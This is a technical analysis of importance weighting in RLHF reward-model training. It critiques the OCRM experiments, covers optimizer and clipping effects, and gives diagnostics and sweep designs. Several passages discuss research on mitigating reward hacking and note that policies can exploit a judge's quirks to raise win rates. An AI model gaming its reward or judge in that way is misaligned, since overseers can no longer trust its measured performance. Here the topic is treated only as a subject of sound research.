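Reward models usually train for far less time than the networks in these experiments. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one epoch worked better than longer schedules for a 72-billion-parameter reward model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also uses one epoch, because preference datasets are small relative to the models' capacity. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, though developers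 typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

During the first epoch, each batch contains pairs the network has not yet trained on, so the expected gradient is that of the weighted loss over all pairs the data policy could produce. The error on new pairs also does not fall to zero, because people disagree about close comparisons and no reward model can predict which way each one will go. Both facts suggest that weights still matter when a reward model trains for one epoch on human labels.

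But a large reward model can memorize its data quickly. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a catastrophic drop in reward model performance during a second epoch, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that several recent projects got strong results with two or more epochs. Noisy labels offer little protection in longer runs, as the experiment with flipped labels showed. Noise-free labels from a gold reward model offer even less, because margins can keep growing on new pairs too.

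Retraining can add epochs unintentionally. If a developer reweights the old pairs and continues training from the previous reward model, the network has already been trained on every pair. Where it has learned large margins, the new weights multiply errors close to zero. Starting again from the pretrained or supervised model avoids this.

Ordinary weight decay is unlikely to preserve the effect of the importance weights. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses a weight decay of 0.1 and learning rates up to 0.00005. One pass over its largest dataset, 263,256 pairs in batches of 512, takes about 500 steps. If the decay works as in the AdamW optimizer, it would shrink the parameters by less than 0.3% in total.

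Evidence that the effect of importance weights fades during training is a poor reason to abandon them in a single-epoch run that starts from a fresh model. It is a serious concern for repeated epochs, especially with gold labels. Training accuracy close to 100% is a warning sign that the effect may be fading.

### Adam and the choice of denominator

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes a step proportional to m/√v. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies m and √v by the same constant, so the step hardly changes. Dividing all importance weights by their average therefore has almost no effect under Adam, whereas under plain gradient descent it has the same effect as changing the learning rate. AdamW applies weight decay directly to the parameters,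 so rescaling the loss does not change the strength of the decay.

Adam reduces differences in gradient size between batches but does not cancel them. With common settings (averaging factors of 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v), suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1 and one batch then has a gradient of 100. That batch moves the parameter by a total of about 30 normal steps rather than 100. Adam acts as a soft cap, since the total cannot exceed about 32 steps however large the gradient is. The large value also stays in v, so the next ordinary batches move the parameter only about 30% as far as before, and 1,000 steps later they still move it less than half as far. An epoch of 278,496 pairs in batches of 256 has only 1,088 steps, so one heavy batch near the start could slow learning for the rest of training.

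The denominator of the loss can also change the effective learning rate. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained policies on mathematics problems using only 20% of the tokens in each response. They divided the loss by either the number of selected tokens or the number of all tokens. By their calculation, dividing by the number of selected tokens makes the update scale about five times as large. When they trained on tokens whose attention was spread over many earlier positions, the policy learned weakly at the smaller scale and had gradient spikes and unstable response lengths at the larger one. Training on tokens with more concentrated attention was stable at both scales.

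This evidence comes from policy training, and the factor of five is calculated from the share of tokens selected, not from measured parameter changes. Li and colleagues used AdamW, which should cancel most of a constant factor in the gradient, so the parameters probably moved less than five times as far. The same choice of denominator arises when pairs with large weights are dropped from a reward model's loss. If a rule dropped 80% of the pairs, dividing by the number of remaining pairs instead of the batch size would multiply the gradient by five. This multiplier varies between batches with the number of remaining pairs, and Adam does not cancel that variation.

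### Gradient-norm clipping

Many training loops also cap the length of each batch's gradient at a threshold, without changing its direction. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 1.0. Shortening the gradient protects against overshooting, but it reduces the influence of every pair in the batch, including those with small weights.

For example, suppose that a batch has 64 pairs, that ∇Δ has length 8 for every pair and that every error is 0.5. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, an ordinary batch has a gradient of length 0.5, which is below the threshold. A single pair with weight 100 raises the length to about 6.3. Gradient clipping then reduces that pair's effective weight to 16 and the influence of the other 63 pairs to 16% of normal. This resembles normalizing the weights over the batch, except that the implicit cap also depends on the current errors.

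That dependence can bias the learned reward. The gradient is larger when the model assigns a low probability to the annotator's choice, so clipping weakens unlikely labels more than likely ones. Suppose that the dataset has many pairs like the heavy one above and that annotators prefer one response 73% of the time (a true margin of 1). If each heavy pair dominates its batch, the average clipped update is zero at a margin of about 3.5, where the reward model predicts that 97% of annotators prefer that response. The weight that clipping effectively applies fails the swapping test, even though the importance weight itself passes. Capping the weights before training reduces the problem because fewer batches reach the clipping threshold.

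### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison between weighted and unweighted reward models should use the same average weight over the dataset, the same denominator and the same starting model. Each version also needs its own learning-rate search, because weights change the size of individual steps even when their average is 1. The developer should record how often gradient clipping occurs in each run and repeat the comparison with a threshold high enough that clipping is rare.

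The most informative additional control is to shuffle the weights randomly among the pairs. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the weights, so it produces similar heavy batches and similar effects on the optimizer, but it removes their connection to the target policy. If shuffled weights improve the reward model as much as the real ones, the gain did not come from correcting for the change of policy.

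The effect of weights changes during training, so evaluations should measure accuracy on the target policy's responses at several checkpoints, alongside training accuracy. A single final score would not reveal a benefit that appears early and then fades. Runs should also use several random data orders, because with Adam a heavily weighted pair can affect later updates in the epoch, so its position matters.

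## How far published results depend on these choices

Ackermann and colleagues ran the main direct test of importance weights in a reward model for text. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), produced better policies than ordinary RLHF on every model and task they tried. But OCRM changes several parts of training at once, and its weights were so close to uniform that the weights probably account for little of the gain.

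### The procedure

The first round was ordinary RLHF. Ackermann and colleagues trained a reward model on the 278,496 pairs that the gold model labelled. They then trained the policy on 100,000 sampled responses with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

Each later round has five steps:

1. Compute the importance weight of every labelled pair from its probabilities under the current policy and the supervised model.
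2. Train a new reward model on the same pairs and labels, multiplying each pair's loss by its altered weight.
3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.
4. Reset the optimizer and the value network, which PPO uses to predict how much reward to expect.
5. Train the policy on another 100,000 sampled responses with the new reward model.

Step 3 is included because the KL penalty should keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. If the weighted reward model is accurate near the current policy, the penalty should keep the policy there rather than near the supervised model. A two-round run has only one weighted reward model, because the data and target policies are the same in the first round, so every weight is 1.

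The labelled pairs came from sampling at temperature 1.0, but during PPO the policy sampled at 0.7, which favours likely tokens. Exact weights would therefore need the policy's probabilities at temperature 0.7 in the numerator. This correction makes almost no difference when the weights are as flat as in these experiments.

### Results against ordinary RLHF

The table shows the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the policy's response above the dataset's reference response. The summaries are of Reddit posts. The chatbot data come from AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset, with the longest examples removed. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

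| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (three seeds) | 62.9 ± 2.7% | 71.4 ± 2.9% | 73.6 ± 1.7% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

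The 6.9-billion-parameter model used GRPO, and the others used PPO. On summaries, PPO trained on 300,000 responses, the same number as three rounds of OCRM.

Only the first row has more than one run. Each of its seeds has its own supervised model and preference data, and the figures after ± are standard deviations. The gain from two rounds is 8.5 points, or about 3.7 standard errors, which would be hard to explain by chance. The third round adds another 2.2 points, about one standard error. The largest gain in the table, 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, partly reflects a weak baseline, since PPO did worse on that model than on the smaller Pythia 1B.

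OCRM also adds little training time. Three rounds with Pythia 1B took 653 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, 19% longer than PPO. In each round, computing the weights took about 10 minutes and training the reward model took 42 minutes.

### How uniform the weights were

Every OCRM result in the table uses η = 0.001 and α = 0.9. These settings cap the weights at 1.0023 and let them fall only a little below 1. A pair with a log-weight of −100, which the target policy would practically never produce, still gets a weight of e^(−0.1), about 0.905. A pair with the largest possible weight therefore counts only 11% more than this one.

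Typical differences are even smaller. Suppose the policy has a KL divergence of 50 per response from the supervised model and log-weights are normally distributed. The log-weights of the labelled pairs then average −100, with a standard deviation of about 14. After tempering, they average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The average hardly matters under AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments. The weights vary by about 1.4% between pairs, and the effective sample size is over 99.9% of the dataset.

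Differences this small should barely affect the learned reward. In the example with three response lengths, η = 0.001 changes the fitted slope by less than 0.001, while exact weights change it by 1.55. If the labels are noise-free, like the gold model's, and the network can adjust a margin independently, a 1.4% larger weight raises that margin by about 0.014.

Ackermann and colleagues justify the exponent η = 0.001 by saying that it approximately gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios for chatbot responses, which have 106 tokens. They suggest approximating the geometric mean as a guideline for choosing the exponent. But the geometric mean over 106 tokens needs an exponent of 1/106, or 0.0094, which is about nine times larger. An exponent of 0.001 would give the geometric mean for a response of 1,000 tokens. For the 53-token summaries, the guideline gives 0.019. A developer who follows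 it will therefore use a considerably stronger correction than the one used for the main results.

These calculations use the formula and settings in the paper. They do not hold if the released code spreads the weights out again after tempering, for example by standardizing them within each batch.

### The sweep over exponents

Ackermann and colleagues varied the exponent in two-round runs on summaries with Pythia 1B, running each setting once. The third and fourth columns below are calculated for the same assumed divergence of 50 per response.

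| η | α | Variation between weights | Effective fraction | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 1.4% | over 99.9% | 74.4% | −6.83 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.4% | over 99.9% | 74.3% | −6.88 |
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 70.0% | −7.36 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 14% | 98% | 74.3% | −6.87 |
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 44% | 84% | 72.2% | −7.12 |
| PPO | – | – | – | 64.4% | −7.92 |

They conclude that the exponent has a noticeable effect, though every value they tried beat PPO. The pattern looks more like noise. The win rate falls by more than 4 points between η = 0.001 and η = 0.003, then returns to its starting level at η = 0.01. It is hard to see why weights that vary by 4% should work worse than weights that vary by 1% or 14%.

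The five win rates span 4.4 points. The two-round method had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across the three seeds of the main experiment, and five runs of one setting with that much variation would typically span nearly 7 points. If all the runs in the sweep shared one supervised model and one dataset, this comparison somewhat overstates their noise. The two runs at η = 0.001 differ by only 0.1 points, which also suggests less noise, but one close pair is weak evidence.

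The PPO baseline for Pythia 1B varies between experiments about as much as results vary within the sweep. PPO scored 64.4% in the sweep, 59.6% in the ablation and 59.7% in a test of longer training, and it averaged 62.9% over three seeds. The two-round method also scored higher in the sweep (74.4%) than in the other two single-run experiments (68.6% in both). Win rates should therefore be compared only with the baseline in the same table.

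These single runs may well be two of the three seeds in the main table. If so, the third two-round result must be about 71.2% to give the reported mean, and the standard deviation of the three results then matches the reported 2.9. The gains over PPO would be 9.0, 10.0 and about 6.5 points. The whole procedure would then have beaten PPO on every seed, which strengthens the case that it is better.

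However, the runs at all five settings in the sweep also moved the KL reference, reset the value network and trained a new reward model. A run with η = 0 would make the same changes but give every pair the same weight. The sweep doesn't include one, so it can't show whether the weights help at all.

### Moving the KL reference

An ablation on summaries with Pythia 1B separates some of the changes, again with one run each:

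| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO, value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO, KL reference moved | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the 9.0 points that two rounds of OCRM gained over PPO. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. The description of the ablation omits how many times the reference moved. If it moved twice, the fair comparison is with three rounds, and the remainder is 4.2 points, though this still comes from one run of each method.

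Moving the reference effectively weakens the KL penalty. If training converges in each round, two rounds with the same reward give the policy that a single round would give with half the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tested whether PPO could match OCRM with a smaller β. A β of 0.03 gave a better gold score than their default of 0.05, but no value they tested matched OCRM, whose own β they had not tuned. A weaker penalty does not fully explain OCRM's advantage, but this test does not separate the effect of the weights from that of the other changes.

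A follow-up with the same lead author studied the moved reference without any weighted reward model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the technique "reference resets" and identify it with the ablation above. They used the same summarization task and the same gold model, but trained the policies with a variant of GRPO:

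| Model | GRPO | GRPO with reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, resets alone did better than three rounds of OCRM, which reached 73.6% in the earlier paper. This shows that a gain as large as OCRM's is possible on this task with a fixed reward model. It isn't a fair comparison of the methods, because the two figures come from different algorithms and resets need many more gradient steps than ordinary training.

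Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues also offer a reason in the follow-up. During training, they repeatedly sampled responses from the policy, had the gold model label them, and measured the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on them. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. If training continued past that point, the size of the policy's gradient and the reward model's loss both fell. The reward model had not changed, so the policy must have moved to responses that the model judged more accurately. They argue that long training between resets favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward, and that sharp maxima are more often errors of the reward model.

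A reward model can become more accurate on the policy's responses without any retraining, which matters for interpreting OCRM. In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues report how good the policies became, but not how accurately each reward model ranked the new policy's responses. The gold model could also have labeled those responses, and comparing the old and new reward models on them would have tested the correction directly.

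The explanation also fits a surprising result in the original paper. Retraining after every 100,000 responses worked better than after every 50,000 or 25,000, and retraining after every 10,000 was much worse. If importance weights drove the gains, frequent retraining should help, because the weights would always reflect a recent policy. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that frequent retraining hurt because the value network is inaccurate for a while after each reset, and its measured error was high at first. But the follow-up also found long intervals important, and it used GRPO, which has no value network.

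### What a new reward model could add without weights

OCRM may still improve on reference resets, even with uniform weights. If training converges in both rounds, the final policy is the one that the average of the two reward models would produce with half the penalty. With resets alone, the two models are the same, so their average has all the errors of the original. Training a second reward model on the same data can produce somewhat different errors if the order of the data or the initial values of the final layer differ, and averaging the two models cancels part of these errors.

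If the errors of the two models have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging the models multiplies that variance by (1 + ρ)/2, a 10% reduction when ρ = 0.8. Models trained from the same starting point on the same labels probably share most of their errors, so the benefit may be modest, but averaging requires no importance weights. Ackermann and colleagues cite several studies in which training against an ensemble of reward models gave better policies.

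But retraining a reward model does not always improve it. One of their baselines, Reward Learning on Policy, samples ten responses per prompt from the current policy and groups those with the same meaning. It labels a response from the largest group as preferred and one from another group as rejected, then retrains the reward model on these artificial labels. With Pythia 1B it reached 57.1 ± 9.7% on summaries, below PPO. The labels may be the cause, since the most common answer need not be the best, so this result is weak evidence about retraining on the original labels.

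### The evidence in favour of the correction

The best evidence that OCRM does more than move the KL reference comes from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On summaries, three rounds of OCRM raised the model's win rate from 80.5% to 89.6%, while reference resets in the follow-up left the win rate at about 82%. The two papers used different reinforcement learning algorithms and different supervised models, and each figure comes from a single run. A gap this large is still hard to attribute to the moved reference, but the new reward models could explain it just as well as the importance weights.

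Further rounds also helped. With Pythia 1B on one seed, the win rate rose from 68.6% after two rounds to 71.7% after three, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. The method also kept its advantage over PPO with smaller preference datasets. This is unsurprising because weights that differ by 1% add almost no noise, whereas exact weights become too noisy when data are scarce.

To check whether the results depended on the gold model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, as both annotator and judge. The model tended to choose whichever summary came first, so in the evaluation they showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. The procedure again improved on PPO, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three. In both experiments the annotator was also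 the judge, so a policy could raise its win rate by learning that annotator's quirks.

The strongest evidence for the weights themselves comes from the two-dimensional example with the tiny reward model, the only experiment in the paper with unaltered weights. The reward model became less accurate on the policy's samples as the policy moved, and retraining with weights produced a model that was more accurate near the new policy. The weights probably explain the improvement, because unweighted retraining on the same data would have optimized for the same poor overall fit as before. The example confirms that the correction works when the model is badly misspecified and the weights are manageable. It may not work as well for a reward model built on a language model, which is much more flexible and has far more extreme exact weights.

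### A second follow-up

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reused OCRM alongside a new method, SignCert-PO. A policy-gradient update makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for its prompt and less likely if it is below. SignCert-PO calculates how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to reverse the direction of this update, and reduces the influence of responses for which a small change would be enough. It does not change the reward model or need the model's training data.

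| Method | Without OCRM | With OCRM (one seed) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO variant | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 57.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0% | 62.3% |

OCRM raised the weak baseline's win rate by almost 37 points. But SignCert-PO raised it even more without retraining anything, so a large improvement over this baseline does not require a better reward model. Adding OCRM to SignCert-PO raised the win rate by another 2.3 points, roughly one standard deviation of the SignCert-PO results. The comparison does not separate the effect of the weights from the effects of retraining or a change of KL reference.

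Three of this paper's five authors also co-wrote the original paper and the reference-reset study, so neither this paper nor that study is an independent replication.

### The missing experiments

The most useful missing run is OCRM with η = 0. Starting from a saved policy after the first round, it requires one more reward model and one more round of PPO, which would take about 211 minutes on the hardware that Ackermann and colleagues used. However, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points between seeds, detecting a true difference of 4.2 points with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about eight seeds per method. Detecting a difference of 1.1 points with the same power would take over a hundred. Running both methods from the same supervised model and dataset would reduce these numbers, because part of the variation would cancel.

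Exponents above 0.03 are untested on language models. At a divergence of 50 per response, an exponent of η = 0.1 would still leave an effective sample size of 38,000 pairs, so Ackermann and colleagues could have tried a correction strong enough to change what the reward model learns. They did not try hard caps either. Nguyen and colleagues did sweep over caps, but for DPO, where the weights change during training. The sweep over η has only one run per setting, so it can't reliably rank even the exponents it includes.

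## Comparing the devices and choosing one for a given dataset

Five preference pairs with log-weights of −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6 are enough to show how the devices differ. The last pair is about 400 times as likely under the target policy as under the data policy, and the first is about 1/400 as likely. The table gives each pair's weight under each device, the heaviest pair's share of the total weight, and the effective sample size (ESS).

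| Device | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Heaviest share | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 0.0025 | 0.14 | 1 | 7.4 | 403 | 98% | 1.04 |
| Self-normalized over all five | 0.00003 | 0.0016 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 4.9 | 98% | 1.04 |
| Dropped above 10 | 0.0025 | 0.14 | 1 | 7.4 | 0 | 87% | 1.3 |
| Tempered, η = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 83% | 1.4 |
| Relative, α = 0.9 | 0.0028 | 0.15 | 1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 63% | 2.0 |
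| Capped at 10 | 0.0025 | 0.14 | 1 | 7.4 | 10 | 54% | 2.2 |
| Self-normalized in batches of two | 0.01 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 40% | 3.4 |
| Tempered, η = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 34% | 4.3 |
| Length-normalized | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 22% | 4.97 |
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 5 |

The row for batches of two averages over all possible partners, and the length-normalized row assumes two responses of 53 tokens in each pair.

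Self-normalizing over all five pairs changes only the scale, so the last pair still has 98% of the weight. The cap of 10 changes only the last weight, reducing it from 55 times the fourth to 1.4 times. If the last pair is dropped instead, the fourth dominates.

Tempering keeps the five pairs in order but shrinks every ratio, including those between small weights. At η = 0.1, the first pair has 10% of the total weight, although the target policy would almost never generate it. The relative weight, a smooth cap, already reduces the fourth pair's weight from 7.4 to 4.5.

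### What the diagnostics measure

The effective sample size measures only how even the weights are. If a bug reversed the sign of every log-weight, the first pair would get a weight of 403 and the last 0.0025, and the effective sample size would still be 1.04. It also doesn't depend on the losses, so it is the same whether the reward model ranks a pair with a large weight correctly by a wide margin or gets it wrong.

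The verl documentation, which covers policy-gradient training, recommends logging diagnostics before applying any correction. Its example code warns if the effective sample size falls below 0.3 of the batch, if the average weight leaves the range from 0.5 to 2, or if the weights' standard deviation exceeds 1. Among the five pairs, η = 0.5 would trigger the first warning and the cap of 10 would not. These thresholds suit the small shifts between policy updates. In the log-normal illustration with exact weights, the effective sample size would fall below 0.3 of the batch for pairs with more than 13 tokens in total.

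Chatterjee and Diaconis warned in 2018 against judging importance weights by an estimated variance, because that estimate depends on the same unreliable weights. They proposed using the largest weight's share of the total instead, with a limit such as 1%. In the illustration, that share would typically be about 4%. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues note in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2024) that this share varies a lot between samples, even large ones.

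Their own diagnostic describes the shape of the upper tail. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest of S weights. They use the top 20% or the top 3√S, whichever is fewer, which would be 1,583 of the 278,496 pairs in the illustration. A tail with shape k has finite moments only up to order 1/k, so the variance is infinite if k is above 0.5. The method then replaces the largest weights by evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. Vehtari and colleagues consider the resulting averages reliable if the estimated shape, k̂, is below

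min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7).

The limit on k is 0.5 for 100 weights, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for more than about 2,000. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the same limit. Solving the first expression for S gives the minimum sample size, 10^(1/(1−k)), which is about 2,200 at k = 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and 10 billion at 0.9. Extra data also help less when the tail is heavy. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many samples, compared with four times for well-behaved weights.

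In the log-normal illustration, k̂ would be roughly 0.9, so the exact weights fail the test. The formula's figure of 10 billion pairs is far too high here, because a log-normal tail gets lighter further out. The second moment of 13,900 implies that 1.4 million pairs would bring the standard error of the average weight down to 10%. Vehtari and colleagues offer the formula only as a guide to the order of magnitude. Still, the test correctly indicates that 278,496 pairs are too few.

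The test is still needed when the weights have an upper limit. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed distribution to estimate averages under a normal distribution, where the weights are always bounded. With 128 dimensions, only a few samples had non-negligible weights. With 1,024 dimensions, the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any weight in the sample, and the estimates behaved as if there were no bound. Language models with a maximum response length also have bounded weights, but the bound is just as irrelevant in practice.

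A developer should compute k̂ from the exact weights rather than the tempered ones. Raising weights to the power η multiplies the shape parameter of a power-law tail by η, so a small enough η can bring k̂ below the limit for any dataset.

### High effective sample size with poor coverage

In the log-normal illustration, the heaviest 280 or so pairs represent half of what the target policy would generate. The table shows their share of the total weight after tempering.

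| η | Effective number | Weight on the 280 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 26,000 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 153,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 253,000 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 278,496 | 0.1% |

At η = 0.1, the effective number of pairs is 91% of the dataset, but the pairs that represent half of the target policy's output have only 0.3% of the influence. Tempering reached that 91% by giving weight to pairs that the target policy rarely generates, and it added no information about the others.

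A developer can measure coverage without labels by sampling pairs of responses from the target policy and finding the share whose log-weight exceeds the largest in the labelled dataset. In the illustration, this share would be about 7%. If the policy has a KL divergence of 50 per response and log-weights are normally distributed, the largest labelled log-weight would be about −35, while the new pairs would average +100. Almost nothing the target policy writes would then resemble the labelled data, yet tempering with η = 0.001 would still give an effective sample size above 99.9%.

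### Validation with importance weights

Developers usually choose a setting by training with several values and comparing the losses on held-out data. If the held-out pairs come from the data policy, this comparison tends to select weights close to uniform, because unweighted training minimizes the loss on that distribution. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying each held-out loss by its exact importance weight. They proved that when each example is held out in turn, the average weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the target loss for a model trained on one fewer example. The proof holds for any model and any loss, so developers can also use this method to estimate a reward model's ranking accuracy.

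One test of weighted validation used it to choose a tempering exponent from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 when fitting a straight line to a curved function. The training set had 150 inputs centred on 1, while the test inputs centred on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 with weighted validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. Choosing the best exponent with knowledge of the test error gave 0.069.

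The mean squared weight in that experiment was only about 15. Held-out pairs also come from the data policy, so the variance of the weights directly affects the validation score, as *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) points out. In the log-normal illustration, a held-out tenth of the pairs would have an effective sample size of 2, and estimating an accuracy of about 70% with a standard error of 2 points would take roughly 7 million held-out pairs.

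*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the noise with a control variate, a term with a known average that cancels part of the random error. This led to better hyperparameter choices than plain weighted validation. But a control variate cannot make up for pairs missing from the data.

The developer can also clip the validation weights, using the same cap for every candidate. With a validation cap of 100, the held-out tenth would have an effective size of about 420, enough for a standard error of about 2 points. But with unlimited data, a reward model trained with a cap of 100 minimizes exactly this clipped loss. Apart from noise, validation will therefore favour a training cap close to whatever validation cap the developer chose.

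### Rules based on the weights alone

Work on off-policy evaluation and learning suggests choosing the cap or exponent that minimizes an estimated bias plus a noise term, as Aouali and colleagues do for exponents. For a cap c and a loss between 0 and 1, a simple version is to minimize

D(c) + √( 2K × M(c) / N ),

where D(c) is the lost mass, M(c) is the mean squared clipped weight, and N is the number of pairs. As in the rule for exponents, K is about 3 for one fixed reward model and larger when training searches over many.

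In the log-normal illustration, the best cap is about 5,000 if K = 3, with a total of 0.19. If K = 1,000, the best cap is about 30, and the total of 0.77 is too large to be very informative about a loss that cannot exceed 1. Ionides's cap of 528 lies between the two. Nobody knows the right K for a large network, so the weights alone narrow the choice of cap only to a range.

When the ratio itself has to be learned, Wang and Goel choose the cap by structural risk minimization, a rule of the same family. Their fitting objective includes a penalty for the complexity of the clipped ratio functions. In their test on wildlife photographs, the prediction sets were meant to contain the right species 80% of the time. Small caps came close to that on average, while caps of 40 and 80 fell significantly short. Those ratios were estimated, so the result doesn't show that a cap of 40 is too high when both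 policies' probabilities are known.

The calculation can also show that no cap will work. In the illustration, a cap that loses only 10% of the target mass leaves an effective sample size of about 500 pairs, which is very few for training a reward model with a billion parameters.

### Fresh labels as a check

The most direct check is to sample pairs from the target policy, have annotators label them, and count how often each reward model ranks the preferred response higher. These pairs need no weights, and about 525 of them would estimate an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of 2 points, the same precision as 7 million old pairs with exact weights. The developer should sample at the temperature used in reinforcement learning and keep the same labelling instructions.

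Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is even more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, about 870 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power at the 5% significance level. A developer can measure how often the models disagree before paying for any labels, and if they disagree on only 1% of pairs, their accuracies differ by at most 1 point.

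The highest-scoring of many candidates will look better than it is, because its score is partly luck. A developer who uses fresh pairs to choose a cap should set aside a second batch to report the final accuracy. Adding the first batch to the training data afterwards is sensible, though a few hundred pairs among 278,496 will have little effect unless they get extra weight.

### Designing an informative sweep

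A sweep is informative only if its settings differ in how much they correct. In the published sweep on reward models, the exponents were all so small that the weights stayed nearly uniform. In the log-normal illustration, exponents of 0.1, 0.27, 0.55 and 0.74 would give effective fractions of about 91%, 50%, 6% and 0.5%. Caps of 10 and 528 would give about the same effective fractions as exponents of 0.55 and 0.74, respectively, so comparing each cap with its matching exponent would show whether the choice between clipping and tempering matters at a given level of noise.

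The sweep also needs an unweighted control (η = 0) that gets as much tuning as the weighted versions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), who tested models outside their training domain and found that carefully tuned unweighted training matched most of the specialized algorithms when every model was selected in the same way.

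A negative exponent is a useful second control, which shifts the training mix away from the target policy. In the three-length example, an exponent of −0.5 raises the fitted slope from +0.78 to +0.97, further from the correct −0.78. If the weights work as intended, accuracy on target-policy pairs should be lower with a negative exponent than without weights. In the illustration, exponents of 0.27 and −0.27 give the same effective sample size, so extra noise could not explain a difference between their results.

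All versions should have the same effective learning rate. Equal average weights do not guarantee this under Adam, so the developer should measure how far the parameters move per step and adjust each version's learning rate until these distances match.

Training the reward models takes much less compute than training the policies, so the sweep can proceed in two stages. The control, the four exponents, the two caps and the negative exponent make eight settings, or 40 reward models with five seeds each. At the speed Ackermann and colleagues report for a one-billion-parameter model, training them would take 28 hours on eight GPUs. Each seed should have its own supervised model and preference data, shared by all eight settings, so that the developer can compare settings within a seed.

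For each reward model, the developer would measure accuracy on target-policy pairs. In their two-dimensional example, Ackermann and colleagues define this accuracy as agreement with the gold model on the ranking of two samples from the current policy. Labeling pairs with a gold model takes almost no effort, so the test can use tens of thousands of them.

The second stage would train policies with only the control and the best one or two settings, but with more seeds, because win rates vary more. Every run should start from the same saved policy and use the same KL reference, penalty and resets. The developer should report the win rate together with the KL divergence from the supervised model, since a policy can also raise its win rate by moving further from that model. If a weighted version raises the win rate but not the accuracy on target-policy pairs, the gain probably did not come from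 correcting for the change of policy.
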